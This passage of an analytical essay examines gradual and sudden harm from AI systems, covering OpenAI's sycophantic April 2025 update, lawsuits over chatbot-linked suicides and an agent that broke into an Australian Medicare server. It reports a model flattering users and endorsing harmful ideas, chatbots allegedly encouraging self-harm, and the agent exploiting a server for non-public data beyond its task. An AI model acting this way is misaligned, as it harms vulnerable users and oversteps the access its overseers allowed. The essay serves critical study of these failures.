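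The April update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent information. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favour agreement. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each change had looked beneficial alone. The company believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

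Two changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together, as an invented example shows. Suppose the primary signal gives 0.80 to a warning about a bad business plan and 0.60 to praise for it, while users' ratings give the warning 0.55 and the praise 0.70. If the primary signal carries 60% of the weight, the warning scores 0.70 and the praise 0.64. Engineers then test two changes separately, each of which lowers that weight by 10 percentage points, and the warning still scores slightly higher in both tests. Together the changes lower the weight to 40%, and the praise scores 0.66 to the warning's 0.65.

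OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It does not describe any test that removed one change at a time, so outsiders cannot tell how much each change contributed. The company also found cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse, but had no evidence that memory does this in general.

By OpenAI's account, the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode also describes the model endorsing harmful ideas.

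OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it, and the results of automated tests of skills and behaviour generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and no test required for launch measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive response from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

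The user trial was unlikely to catch the fault because it relied on much the same evidence as the new reward signal. The training had rewarded replies that people liked, and the trial then confirmed that people liked them. The testers who had doubts were instead judging how the model ought to behave.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

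This failure therefore has an identifiable model version, a start date, a probable cause and a remedy. OpenAI had kept the old model and could restore it for all users at once.

However, restoring the earlier model did not undo what users had already done on the flattering version's advice. If someone had resigned because ChatGPT praised the idea, the rollback did not reverse the resignation. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and neither of OpenAI's two accounts reports what any of them did on that advice.

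A milder form of the flattery existed before the update and remained after OpenAI withdrew it, so only the sudden increase has a date. OpenAI writes that its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and Cheng and colleagues later found the same tendency in models from several companies.

### The lawsuits and what they have established

The first prominent case over a death concerned a different company, Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that the judge let all but one of her claims proceed. At that stage an American court assumes the claimant's account is true and decides only whether the law would offer a remedy, so the judge did not decide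 whether the app harmed her son.

No jury heard the evidence. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies also agreed in principle to settle with other families, according to Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026).

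The best-known case against OpenAI is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which Matthew and Maria Raine filed in August 2025 after the death of their 16-year-old son Adam. According to the law firm Tyson & Mendes's summary of the complaint, Adam began using ChatGPT in September 2024 to help him study, and his parents allege that it later encouraged him to harm himself and told him how. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death, and has said in court that the chatbot told him more than a hundred times to seek help.

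Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released the flattering update, so that update cannot have contributed to his death. People easily conflate the two events because they involve the same product in the same month.

In February 2026 a California judge combined the Raines' case with eleven others. The order, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), paused all the cases until the courts assigned a judge to manage them. OpenAI had supported the request to combine them, and the Raines had opposed it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a legal blog, notes that five of the eight cases in the original request are over deaths, two of them involving minors. In the other three, people who survived say that ChatGPT gave them delusions.

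The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that the eight cases belong together because all involve GPT-4o, harm from April 2025 onwards and the same version of the product. But GPT-4o was the name of a series of models, which OpenAI had changed repeatedly. Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old in one of the cases, died in July 2025, nearly three months after OpenAI withdrew the April update, so if ChatGPT contributed to his death, a different version did so. The lawyers may still be right that all the versions shared a dangerous design, but a persistent feature of the product is harder to date than a bad release.

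CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports on a mother who blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and that eight more states did so on 14 October. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of promising safety that its products did not have. They also cite the models' flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to increase engagement and make users dependent.

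That allegation conflicts with OpenAI's description of the April update as a mistake. Both could be partly true, since a company can want people to return more often without wanting a model that endorses whatever they say. OpenAI's account shows that it trained on users' approval and released the model because users approved of it, but not whether anybody there noticed that flattery increased use and welcomed the increase. Internal messages could settle that question, and the lawsuits may make them public.

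Four individuals or families sued in San Francisco on the same day as the eight states. Their lawyers expect the cases to join the combined proceeding. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation representing the plaintiffs, describes three of the cases. Mathias Habib, 15, died by suicide after philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. The complaint alleges that these conversations convinced him that life was suffering. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works allege that months of manipulation by the chatbot made them psychotic, and say they are now recovering.

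All of these claims remain allegations, because none of the settlements and orders described here decides whether a chatbot caused a death or a delusion. The Los Angeles jury that ruled against Meta and YouTube, by contrast, had heard evidence about one woman's life.

### Months of conversation and a single reply

If the plaintiffs are right, the harm built up gradually. Adam Raine had used ChatGPT for about seven months. Mathias Habib's father describes "a few conversations" over three months, while his lawyer describes months of philosophical discussion, so the amount of exposure in that case is uncertain. Over several months, a person might come to trust a chatbot more than his friends and see his life the way the chatbot describes it, which resembles the accumulation Nixon describes.

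The evidence is quite unlike Nixon's, though, because software records the conversation. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots (2026)*, published by a law journal at the University of Minnesota, quotes a chatbot reply that reads as a farewell, which Zane Shamblin received at around 4 a.m. on the day he died. Investigators can establish which version of the model produced the reply, what came before it and whether any safeguard operated.

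In August 2025, OpenAI said that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones, where parts of the model's safety training may degrade. Because each reply depends on the conversation so far, hundreds of messages in which the user and the chatbot have agreed that life is hopeless may outweigh the training that would have made the model recommend a crisis line. The safeguard would then weaken gradually but fail at an identifiable moment, when the model sends a reply that should have recommended a crisis line and didn't.

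A developer can test this directly:

1. Take a logged conversation, with the permission of the user or the family, and cut it off after 20, 200 and 2,000 messages.
2. Add the same message expressing distress at each point.
3. Have the model write the next reply a hundred times from each point, and count how many replies respond safely.
4. Repeat the test with a newer version of the model.

If 99% of a model's replies were safe after 20 messages but only 80% were safe after 2,000, the length of the conversation would have weakened the safeguard. If 99% of a newer version's replies were safe at every length, the developer would have evidence that it had fixed the fault.

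Nobody can rerun Mathias Habib's three months with a different chatbot, or without one. So while logs can show what the software did and when, determining how it affected him requires other evidence, such as his friends' recollections and his medical history.

There may also be no single reply to blame. Suppose a boy reads forty pages of discussion about whether life is mostly suffering, each a little bleaker than the last. The topic is ordinary philosophy, and a reviewer who read any one page might find nothing wrong. A better response to open talk of suicide would help only at the end, if he mentioned it. To prevent the gradual change, a company would have to limit how long a conversation with a child can stay on one theme, or notice the direction it was taking. TikTok's remedy for runs of sad videos addresses the same problem in a feed.

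### Whether fast and slow harm can be separated

Christian and Dowler (2019), in *Slow and Fast Violence*, object to sorting violence by speed. The two feminist geographers point out that Nixon largely overlooked decades of feminist writing about everyday, gradual harm. They propose treating fast and slow violence as a "single complex", a phrase they take from the geographer Rachel Pain's work on war and domestic abuse.

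They argue that slow and sudden violence produce each other. Everyday expressions of hatred can lead to a hate crime, and governments can use one terrorist attack to justify a generation of oppressive policing. They also quote the anthropologist Christen Smith, who argues that the police kill black men quickly, with bullets and batons, while the long-term effects of the same violence kill black women slowly.

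The chatbot cases fit this argument well. In the plaintiffs' account, months of conversation led to a sudden death that the families will live with for decades. The order was reversed in the April update, where a fault that lasted only a few days may have led some users to make decisions with much longer-lasting effects.

Christian and Dowler also explain why people so rarely hold anyone responsible for slow harm. When an injury develops privately over a long time, others come to see it as the victim's own problem. Their example is a cancer caused by scattered toxins, which people treat as one person's misfortune. In the Raine case, OpenAI has pointed to suicidal thoughts that it says began years before Adam used ChatGPT, and to his breaking its terms of use. These facts may be relevant, and a court must consider other causes. But they also shift attention from the product to the boy's private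 history, which is the pattern Christian and Dowler describe.

Christian and Dowler's argument is less useful as a guide to what a company should do. A fault in training and a user's growing dependence may be inseparable in one person's life but still require different work, because restoring an old model, which engineers can do in a day, does not restore an old friendship. Christian and Dowler also keep the distinction between fast and slow violence, because the public and governments still give fast violence more attention and a single new word would hide that inequality.

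They hope that linking the two will lead people to treat slow harm with some of the urgency they give fast harm. With chatbots, this risks exaggeration. After a teenager's death makes headlines, readers may take ordinary loneliness among heavy users for an early stage of the same process. The trials described earlier found small average effects on loneliness and attachment, and did not show that these develop into crises. Finding out whether they do in a few vulnerable people would require research that follows those people.

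### A break-in that nobody noticed for months

Harm that happens quickly can also stay hidden, as slow harm often does. On 19 June 2026, between about 4 and 5 a.m. eastern Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, and this one was an internal version without the usual safeguards. Somebody had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

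The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another government institute. It then found a way to make the Medicare server carry out instructions without a password, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records or deleted anything.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, it emailed the public tip-off address of the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff there first saw the email about a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach only after nine days. Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained OpenAI had taken "way too long".

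The harm took about an hour, but the institutional response took months. OpenAI needed up to 54 days to find the break-in among its records, and another 29 to tell anyone in Australia. Better monitoring would shorten the first delay, and a legal deadline for disclosure would shorten the second. Neither would have helped with Agent Orange, because much of the illness had not yet developed and there was nothing to disclose about it. In Freetown, by contrast, residents watched the pollution accumulate for decades.

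People who call any undetected AI problem slow violence are therefore confusing a delay in the injury itself, as in Nixon's cases, with a delay only in the news of it, as at the Medicare site.

| | Gradual harm | Discrete model failure |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | No particular day; it builds over months or years | A release, a reply or a break-in with a recorded time |
| Cause | Many small influences, including the user's own choices | One version or missing safeguard, or a few changes in combination |
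| Evidence | Comparisons between groups of people over time | Logs, release records and repeat tests of the model |
| Reversibility | Often unknown; habits and lost friendships may outlast the exposure | Engineers can restore the software, though not always what users did or lost |
| Remedy | A different objective, limits on use and long-term measurement | A rollback, a repair or a new test before release |

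In the chatbot lawsuits, the onset belongs in the first column and much of the evidence belongs in the second. This makes it difficult to choose a remedy, and it is why a company and its critics can look at the same log and disagree about what kind of problem it records.

### What each mistake costs

If OpenAI's staff had blamed ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 on a lonely society that wants to hear it is right, they would have had no reason to ask which reward signal had changed, and the flattering version would have stayed in use. That explanation may be partly true, but it treats a fixable fault as a condition of modern society. This mistake is attractive to critics, who can connect a bad update to large questions about modern life, and convenient for a company, which shares the blame with the whole culture.

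Engineers are more likely to make the opposite mistake and treat a chronic effect as a series of bugs. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, had found OpenAI's first explanation thin and welcomed the second. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (Willison, 2025), he compared the second to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was "an AI personality bug", which is a fair description of the April update. For an outage report, engineers find what changed, reverse it and add a test so that it does not happen again.

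The method fails when change is gradual. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's replies are flattering, and the company blocks any update that raises this share by more than two percentage points. The next ten updates each raise it by 1.5 points. All ten pass, and 25% of replies are now flattering. If the company had compared each update with the original version instead of the latest one, it would have blocked the second update. This is the problem of Parfit's harmless torturers again. A holdout group left on the original version would also have revealed it.

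Most of the improvements OpenAI promised after April 2025 concern model releases. It said it would test for sycophancy, let doubts about a model's behaviour block a launch even when its metrics are good, and let some users try an early version. These measures should catch another version like April's. They would not detect the effect Ibrahim and colleagues reported, in which people who talked to an agreeable AI for three weeks became less satisfied with their social lives, because this can happen without any single reply being alarming.

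OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, comes closer to the chronic problem. In it, the company admits that it relied too heavily on immediate reactions and paid too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. This would discourage flattery that users soon tire of, but a person who has become dependent on a chatbot may report being satisfied with it for years.

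### What incident reports leave out

Public incident databases repeat the engineers' mistake. The OECD runs a monitor that gathers news stories about AI and sorts them into incidents, where harm has occurred, and hazards, where harm could plausibly occur. One entry, *Potential Manipulation by AI Chatbots Raises Ethical Concerns*, covers several articles warning that chatbots can use private data to personalise persuasion. The monitor classed it as a hazard because the articles described no specific event in which anyone was harmed. An AI system wrote that explanation, and the OECD says the monitor's contents do not represent its official views.

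The classification was correct, since the articles were warnings about the future. But gradual harm may never generate a story about harm that has already happened. Zhao and colleagues found that people who gave up AI assistants became slightly less lonely, which suggests that using them had made some people slightly lonelier. A reporter could not name a victim of that harm or say when it happened. The OECD's definition of an incident covers a series of events and harm to a group, but its monitor depends on newspapers, and Nixon complained in 2011 that newspapers overlook harm that isn't tied to an event.

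European law has a similar bias, although its wording leaves more room for gradual harm. The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A suicide after months of conversation could qualify, because the link may be indirect and the Act does not require the cause to be sudden. A small rise in loneliness among ten million people probably would not, since none of them has suffered serious harm.

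The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, uses this definition to set reporting deadlines for the companies that make the most capable models. Once a company learns that its model was involved, it has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the EU's AI Office, ten to report a death, and fifteen to report serious harm to physical or mental health. If the Medicare site had been European and the breach had counted as serious, the 29 days that OpenAI took after recording the incident would have far exceeded the limit. The code therefore addresses the delay that angered the Australian government, but only for failures that happen on a particular day.

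The code also says that a company's report should give the dates on which the incident began and ended, or best estimates of them, and set out the chain of events and the outputs that led to the harm. These requirements are sensible for a chatbot's replies on the night of a death, but a company could hardly meet them for a user who has seen less of his friends each year since 2024.

Gradual persuasion comes under a different part of the code, which requires companies to assess "harmful manipulation" as a model risk whether or not anything has gone wrong. But the code describes this as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make important decisions. A chatbot whose warmth makes users dependent, with no strategy behind it, fits that description poorly.

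Public health authorities use different systems to count sudden and gradual harms. Doctors have to report a case of cholera promptly, whereas governments track obesity by weighing and measuring a sample of the population every year. Incident databases for AI resemble cholera reporting. A low count of manipulation cases in them is therefore weak evidence about gradual effects, just as a lack of urgent reports about obesity would be weak evidence that people had stopped gaining weight.

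## Whether "violence" is the right word, and what other terms offer

Public health authorities measure obesity every year without calling it violence, although companies profit from the food that contributes to it. Researchers could study the gradual effects of feeds and chatbots in the same way, without using the word "violence". Nixon uses it because he wants people to take slow poisoning as seriously as an attack. Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about whether harm without physical force counts as violence. The question is harder for persuasion than for pollution, because the harm is usually milder and people seek out the products that may cause it.

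### Force and violation

*Two Concepts of Violence* (Bufacchi, 2005) distinguishes a narrow view of violence, as an intentional act of excessive or destructive force, from a wide view, as a violation of someone's rights. A mugging fits both definitions. But a boxer hits his opponent hard without violating any right, because the opponent agreed to fight, and a forger violates rights without touching anyone. Bufacchi suggests that the narrow view starts from the person who acts and the wide view from the person who suffers.

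Galtung (1969), in *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research*, defined violence even more broadly, as any influence that keeps people's bodily or mental lives below what they could have been, provided the shortfall was avoidable. By this definition, a death from tuberculosis in the eighteenth century was not violence, because probably nobody could have prevented it. The same death today is, because doctors can treat the disease. The harm need not be intended, and Galtung thought that an ethics concerned only with intention would catch minor harms but miss major ones.

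Galtung also argued that rewards can restrict people as much as punishments do, which comes close to describing engagement optimisation. His example was consumer society, which richly rewards people who consume and does not punish those who don't. He called such a system "based on promises of euphoria" and thought it narrowed what people do. He thought it might be better than a system of punishments because it gives pleasure, but worse because it is more manipulative and less open. A feed that rewards every visit with something amusing would fit this description if its users ended up with narrower lives than they could have had.

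People disagree about what a fuller mental life would be, so Galtung proposed counting only widely shared values, though he found this unsatisfactory. By this test, keeping literacy lower than it could be is violence, but keeping Christianity lower is not. A feed that made people depressed would be violent, but one that made them more conservative, as X's did in the 2023 experiment, would not, because people don't generally agree that conservatism is a loss.

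The philosopher C. A. J. Coady rejects definitions as wide as this in his encyclopedia entry *Violence* (1998). He objects that they confuse people, who use "violence" to mean beatings and torture, not unfair taxes. He also thinks they encourage the belief that all social evils are really the same problem and have the same solution, when stricter gun laws might reduce shootings but do nothing about poverty. Finally, he thinks they make violence wrong by definition, so that nobody can ask whether it is sometimes justified. He believes it is, and gives the example of a police marksman in Melbourne who killed a gunman firing at strangers.

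In another essay, Coady points out that Galtung's definition would make it violence to give someone a sleeping pill at their request, because the pill leaves them below their potential for a few hours. Small effects on mood raise the same problem. If Facebook lowers its users' mood by 0.06 SD, and they could avoid this by leaving, the definition makes Facebook violent, along with any good novel that keeps people up too late.

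*Structural Violence* (2008) argues that a careful reading of Galtung answers each of Coady's criticisms. Galtung's article partly supports this. He writes that untruthfulness is always violence but may sometimes be the least evil, so he did not make violence wrong by definition. He also calls for action against both personal and structural violence, and does not suggest that one remedy will do for both. The charge of confusion is harder to answer, because Galtung himself sometimes wrote "social injustice" instead of "structural violence" to avoid overworking the word "violence".

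Coady's own definition is narrower, but it includes some psychological force, as when a parent cruelly humiliates a vulnerable child until the child collapses. The pressure in such cases is immediate and specific, and it overwhelms the victim. A feed that slightly worsens someone's mood over six weeks doesn't fit this description. A chatbot reply that urged a suicidal person to act would come closer, but Coady also thinks violence involves an intention to injure, and the company behind the chatbot may have had none.

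Requiring intention would also exclude much of Nixon's own material. US forces sprayed Agent Orange to strip forests and destroy crops, not to make people ill thirty years later. On Coady's definition, which includes damage to property, the spraying was violent towards the crops but apparently not towards the people who developed cancer. That is hard to accept, and a more plausible definition would count an act as violent if the person responsible foresaw serious injury and went ahead anyway. The case against a platform would then depend on how serious the injury was and what its managers knew about it.

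Finlay, in *The concept of violence in international theory*, identifies two assumptions that depend on a narrow definition of violence. They are that violence differs enough from other harms to deserve its own category, and that it is especially hard to justify. People also tend to accept force as a response to violence, as in Coady's Melbourne case. Critics of feeds mostly ask for different default settings, which is the usual response to a badly designed product rather than to an assault.

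### Consent and benefit

People choose feeds and chatbots, often enjoy them and sometimes benefit, whereas nobody in Bien Hoa chose to eat dioxin or gained anything from it. Twitter's users slightly preferred its ranked feed overall, and most ChatGPT users in Zhao and colleagues' trial used AI mainly to get things done.

Consent does not settle whether something is violent. Coady argues that boxing is violent although both fighters agree to it, because each is trying to injure the other. Consent matters more to whether a company has wronged its users, which depends on what they agreed to.

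In *Some Reflections on Violence*, Campbell distinguishes damage inflicted against a person's legitimate wishes, damage the person welcomes after reflection, and damage where it makes no sense to speak of consent. Users welcome the videos in a feed, but few welcome the damage, which they either accept in exchange for the videos or don't know about. It makes no sense to speak of consent for children born after the spraying in Vietnam, and an eleven-year-old's agreement to a platform's terms of service is barely more meaningful as consent.

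Bufacchi (2022), in *Three questions about violence*, separates violence that is unwanted from violence that is unconsented. The distinction is also useful for milder harms. Someone may agree to use a personalised feed but not want the anxiety it causes. Someone else may want a chatbot's flattery every evening without having been asked whether the company could use it to keep them coming back.

Critics reply that consent is weak when a system shapes the wants it satisfies. If a man has developed a taste for alarming videos because his feed showed them to him for two years, the feed has partly created his wish to see more. This is an example of preference shift.

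But teachers also change what people want. What matters is whether people would accept the change if they knew how it had come about. A piano pupil usually would, but a man probably would not if he learned that a feed had made him more afraid of crime because frightened people open the app more often. Researchers could explain to users how a feed had selected their posts and ask whether they wanted to continue using it.

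How much control users have lost is also in doubt. White (2024), in *Automated Influence and Value Collapse*, disputes the common claim that persuasive design seizes people's attention and they cannot prevent it. Many psychologists no longer divide attention neatly into the kind people direct and the kind a stimulus captures, because past experience, mood and motivation also affect it. White adds that targeted advertising mostly fails. In one 2009 study, about 8% of users accounted for 85% of clicks on advertisements, and a more recent report suggests that about a third of clicks on display advertisements are accidental or fraudulent.

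The figures on advertising are only partly relevant, because an advertisement may hold someone's attention for a second, while a feed can hold it for hours and change their habits without selling them anything. White still looks for harm from automated influence, but in its effect on people's values, drawing on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea that people can replace rich values with simple measures. For example, someone who joined Twitter to discuss ideas may end up chasing likes.

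Some smartphone owners in *Digital Addiction* chose to limit their own screen time, which supports both sides. Their earlier use was poor evidence of consent, but they could recognise the problem and act on it, so the apps had not fully determined what they wanted. For most adults, the reply therefore weakens consent but does not cancel it. Where consent does fail, the company can no longer use it as an excuse, but someone still has to show that the product caused harm.

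### Concept creep

The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" in 2016 for the gradual widening of words such as abuse, bullying and trauma. In his account, a word can spread outwards to new kinds of case and downwards to milder ones. Bullying, for instance, originally meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. The word spread outwards when people applied it to behaviour in offices and online, and downwards when they stopped requiring the behaviour to be repeated or intended.

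Nixon mainly extended "violence" to different kinds of events that can be as harmful as sudden attacks. A slow poisoning, for example, can kill as many people as a bombing. Calling a small fall in mood "violence" also extends the word to less severe harms. A reader can therefore accept Nixon's extension but reject calling the average effects of social media "violence".

Haslam saw benefits in concept creep, because it can draw attention to suffering that people used to ignore. But he also worried that it leads people to treat ordinary experience as illness and to see themselves as helpless victims. Anderson and Wood raised a similar worry about the word "addiction". Using the word "violence" could also make readers lose sight of the difference between a bad month on Instagram and the murder of Meareg Amare.

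Those who defend the word answer that rejecting it also has a drawback. If violence means only sudden attacks, people who suffer a gradual injury have to explain why anyone should care, and others may treat the injury as a private misfortune, as Christian and Dowler observed. Police dealing with domestic abuse, for example, long looked for bruises, but a man could control his wife's money, telephone and friendships for years without leaving any. Campaigners insisted that this control was also abuse.

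In 2015, England and Wales made controlling or coercive behaviour a crime. Prosecutors must show that the behaviour was repeated or continuous, that it had a serious effect on the victim, and that the offender knew or ought to have known it would. They do not have to show that it was violent. Campaigners were right that a narrow idea of violence had hidden a serious injury, but the offence describes a pattern of conduct and its effect, and does not depend on calling that conduct violence. A law on harmful design could also describe the conduct and its effect without relying on the word.

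### Manipulation without a measurable loss

Most of the evidence about persuasion concerns its effects on people. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, distinguish between harm from the outcome of persuasion and harm from its process. Rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts and sound reasons, does no harm as a process, but its outcome can still be harmful. In their example, an AI gives someone good reasons to eat more healthily, and the person develops an eating disorder.

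Manipulation exploits people's biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to undermine their decision-making. On many philosophical accounts, it wrongs them even if everything turns out well. Suppose a chatbot frightens a man with invented cancer statistics until he sees a doctor, who finds a tumour early enough to treat it. He is much better off, but the chatbot has still manipulated him. Someone who looked for slow violence by looking for casualties, as Nixon does, would find none in this case.

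In an experiment by Velez and colleagues, a secretly slanted assistant changed almost nobody's mind. A company that did this to its customers would do little measurable damage, but it would hide from them that their assistant was taking sides. Customers could reasonably object to that without proving that the slant had changed anyone's mind.

Wrongs of this kind also add up differently. Someone who receives a manipulative message every day for a year has been subjected to 365 attempts at manipulation, even if each attempt is a minor wrong and its effect fades before the next arrives. How fast effects fade therefore matters a great deal to harm from outcomes, but much less to harm from the process.

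El-Sayed and colleagues also have practical reasons for starting with the process. Advice to count calories may help one person and endanger another who is already underweight, and a developer often can't tell which of them is asking. But the developer can check whether a model uses fear or false claims to persuade. Their definition of manipulative output does not require that the model intend to manipulate, so it can apply to a model that has learned to flatter because users approve of flattery.

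On their account, personalisation carries little process harm in itself. Reminding someone with a history of burnout to take a break is both personalised and rational. The danger is that the same kind of knowledge makes manipulation more effective, for instance when scaremongering targets someone prone to anxiety. They admit that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, since a fitness coach may cite good medical evidence and shame a client about his body in the same session.

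Their approach also has a gap around feeds, because it covers AI-generated text and includes recommender systems only where they work together with generative AI. Firullo would call honest, cheerful dieting videos jointly harmful, but each one would pass a check for manipulation. Checking only for manipulation may therefore miss the woman watching the videos, just as counting only casualties will miss the man with the tumour.

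### Attention as a moral skill

A feed might also weaken people's ability to pay attention well, which surveys of mood and opinion do not measure. Schuster and Lazar (2024) argue in *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation* that this ability is a moral skill, which involves attending to the right things, to the right degree, in the right way and for the right reasons. A babysitter who spends the whole evening absorbed in her phone is negligent even if the child sleeps soundly throughout, but one who looks at her phone while listening for noises from the bedroom is not.

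Skills need practice, and automation reduces it. Drivers who always use an automatic gearbox become worse at using a manual one, and people in partly self-driving cars tend to stop watching the road. Schuster and Lazar think that people who let recommender systems decide what deserves their attention may lose some ability to decide for themselves, even away from the screen.

They think something would be missing even if a feed always chose well. A feed might reliably show a man the posts of a depressed friend, and he might reply kindly to each one. If her posts then disappear from his feed and he forgets about her, he was relying on the software to do part of what friendship requires of him. A researcher would record no distress in him, and he may never notice the change.

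This harm would be gradual and hard to see, but Schuster and Lazar acknowledge that their evidence for it is indirect and correlational. They blame this partly on platforms, which do not let independent researchers run the necessary experiments. A company that keeps a holdout group of users on unranked feeds could test part of the claim by comparing how often they and users with ranked feeds contact friends who have stopped posting.

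As a remedy, they propose software built on a large language model that would talk to users about their values and then filter online content for them. This might serve people better than ranking by clicks, but the software would still be choosing for them, so the worry about lost practice also applies to it. A sycophantic model might also too readily accept a user's flattering account of his own values.

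### What the rival terms pick out

Several other terms describe gradual harm from AI or data without calling it violence. The plainest is "systemic, delayed harms", which means only that the harms affect groups and appear late. The term doesn't identify who is responsible, but *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* holds that moral responsibility does not shift from people to software as the software becomes more "agentic", meaning more able to pursue a goal over time without detailed instructions or supervision. It compares the people behind such systems to employers, who can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee injures someone. The paper also expects the harms to fall often on marginalised people, though the term would fit just as well if they fell on everybody equally.

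Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who worked on the simulation of political feeds described earlier, has proposed the idea of accumulative AI risk. In her account, many smaller harms, including manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, gradually weaken a society until a shock that it could once have survived brings it down. She contrasts this with a sudden catastrophe caused by one very powerful system. The damage accumulates in institutions, so the risk could grow even if each person's opinions soon recovered. Researchers can measure the separate harms, but they have no good way to tell how close a society is to collapse. With so many causes, it would also be difficult to say who was responsible.

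Jan Kulveit and colleagues used "gradual disempowerment" in 2025 to mean humanity's loss of influence over the economy, culture and the state. This is broader than the disempowerment that Sharma and colleagues looked for in single conversations. Companies and governments now have reasons to keep people reasonably content, because they need them as workers, customers, soldiers and taxpayers. Those reasons weaken if AI systems take over these roles. This can happen without anyone intending it, because each decision to replace a person may make sense to whoever makes it. Some parts of the process are measurable, such as the share of national income that goes to workers. But the term doesn't fit a teenager whose feed makes her miserable very well, since her influence over the economy may not have changed.

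The legal scholar Omri Ben-Shahar's article *Data Pollution* (2019) is a closer parallel to Nixon. He argues that privacy law focuses on the people whose data a company takes and overlooks the harm that using the data does to everyone else. He proposes borrowing tools from environmental law, such as limits on data collection, taxes on data and liability for data spills. His point is also an answer to the argument from consent, because a user who agrees to share her clicks helps to train a system that selects posts for other people, and she cannot consent on their behalf.

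The term "data pollution" identifies the company that collects the data as the source of harm, just as "pollution" identifies a factory. Officials could tax companies on how much data they hold, but that amount is a weak guide to harm, since a weather service may hold a great deal of data and hurt nobody. The term also covers leaks and discrimination, which have little to do with persuasion.

| Term | What it picks out | Who is responsible | What researchers could measure | Concern for the poor |
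|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow violence | Gradual, delayed and scattered harm that few people recognise | Often a particular company or government | Build-up and delay, given a comparison group | Central |
| Systemic, delayed harms | Harm to groups that appears late | Developers and companies, though the term names nobody | Differences between groups over time | Expected, but not part of the definition |
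| Accumulative AI risk | Many harms that together could bring a society down | Many people and firms | Each harm, but not the point of collapse | Not central |
| Gradual disempowerment | Loss of human influence over society | Often nobody in particular | Some signs, such as workers' share of income | Not central |
| Data pollution | Damage to the public from the use of data | The company that collects the data | The amount of data, more easily than the damage | Not central |

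"Systemic, delayed harms" is the most accurate of these terms for the psychological effects of feeds and chatbots, because a researcher can use it without first deciding whether anyone has committed violence or whether society is at risk. It is also the easiest to ignore, and it does not address who suffers most. Researchers who use it would have to study that separately, for example by reporting effects by income and running trials in poorer countries.
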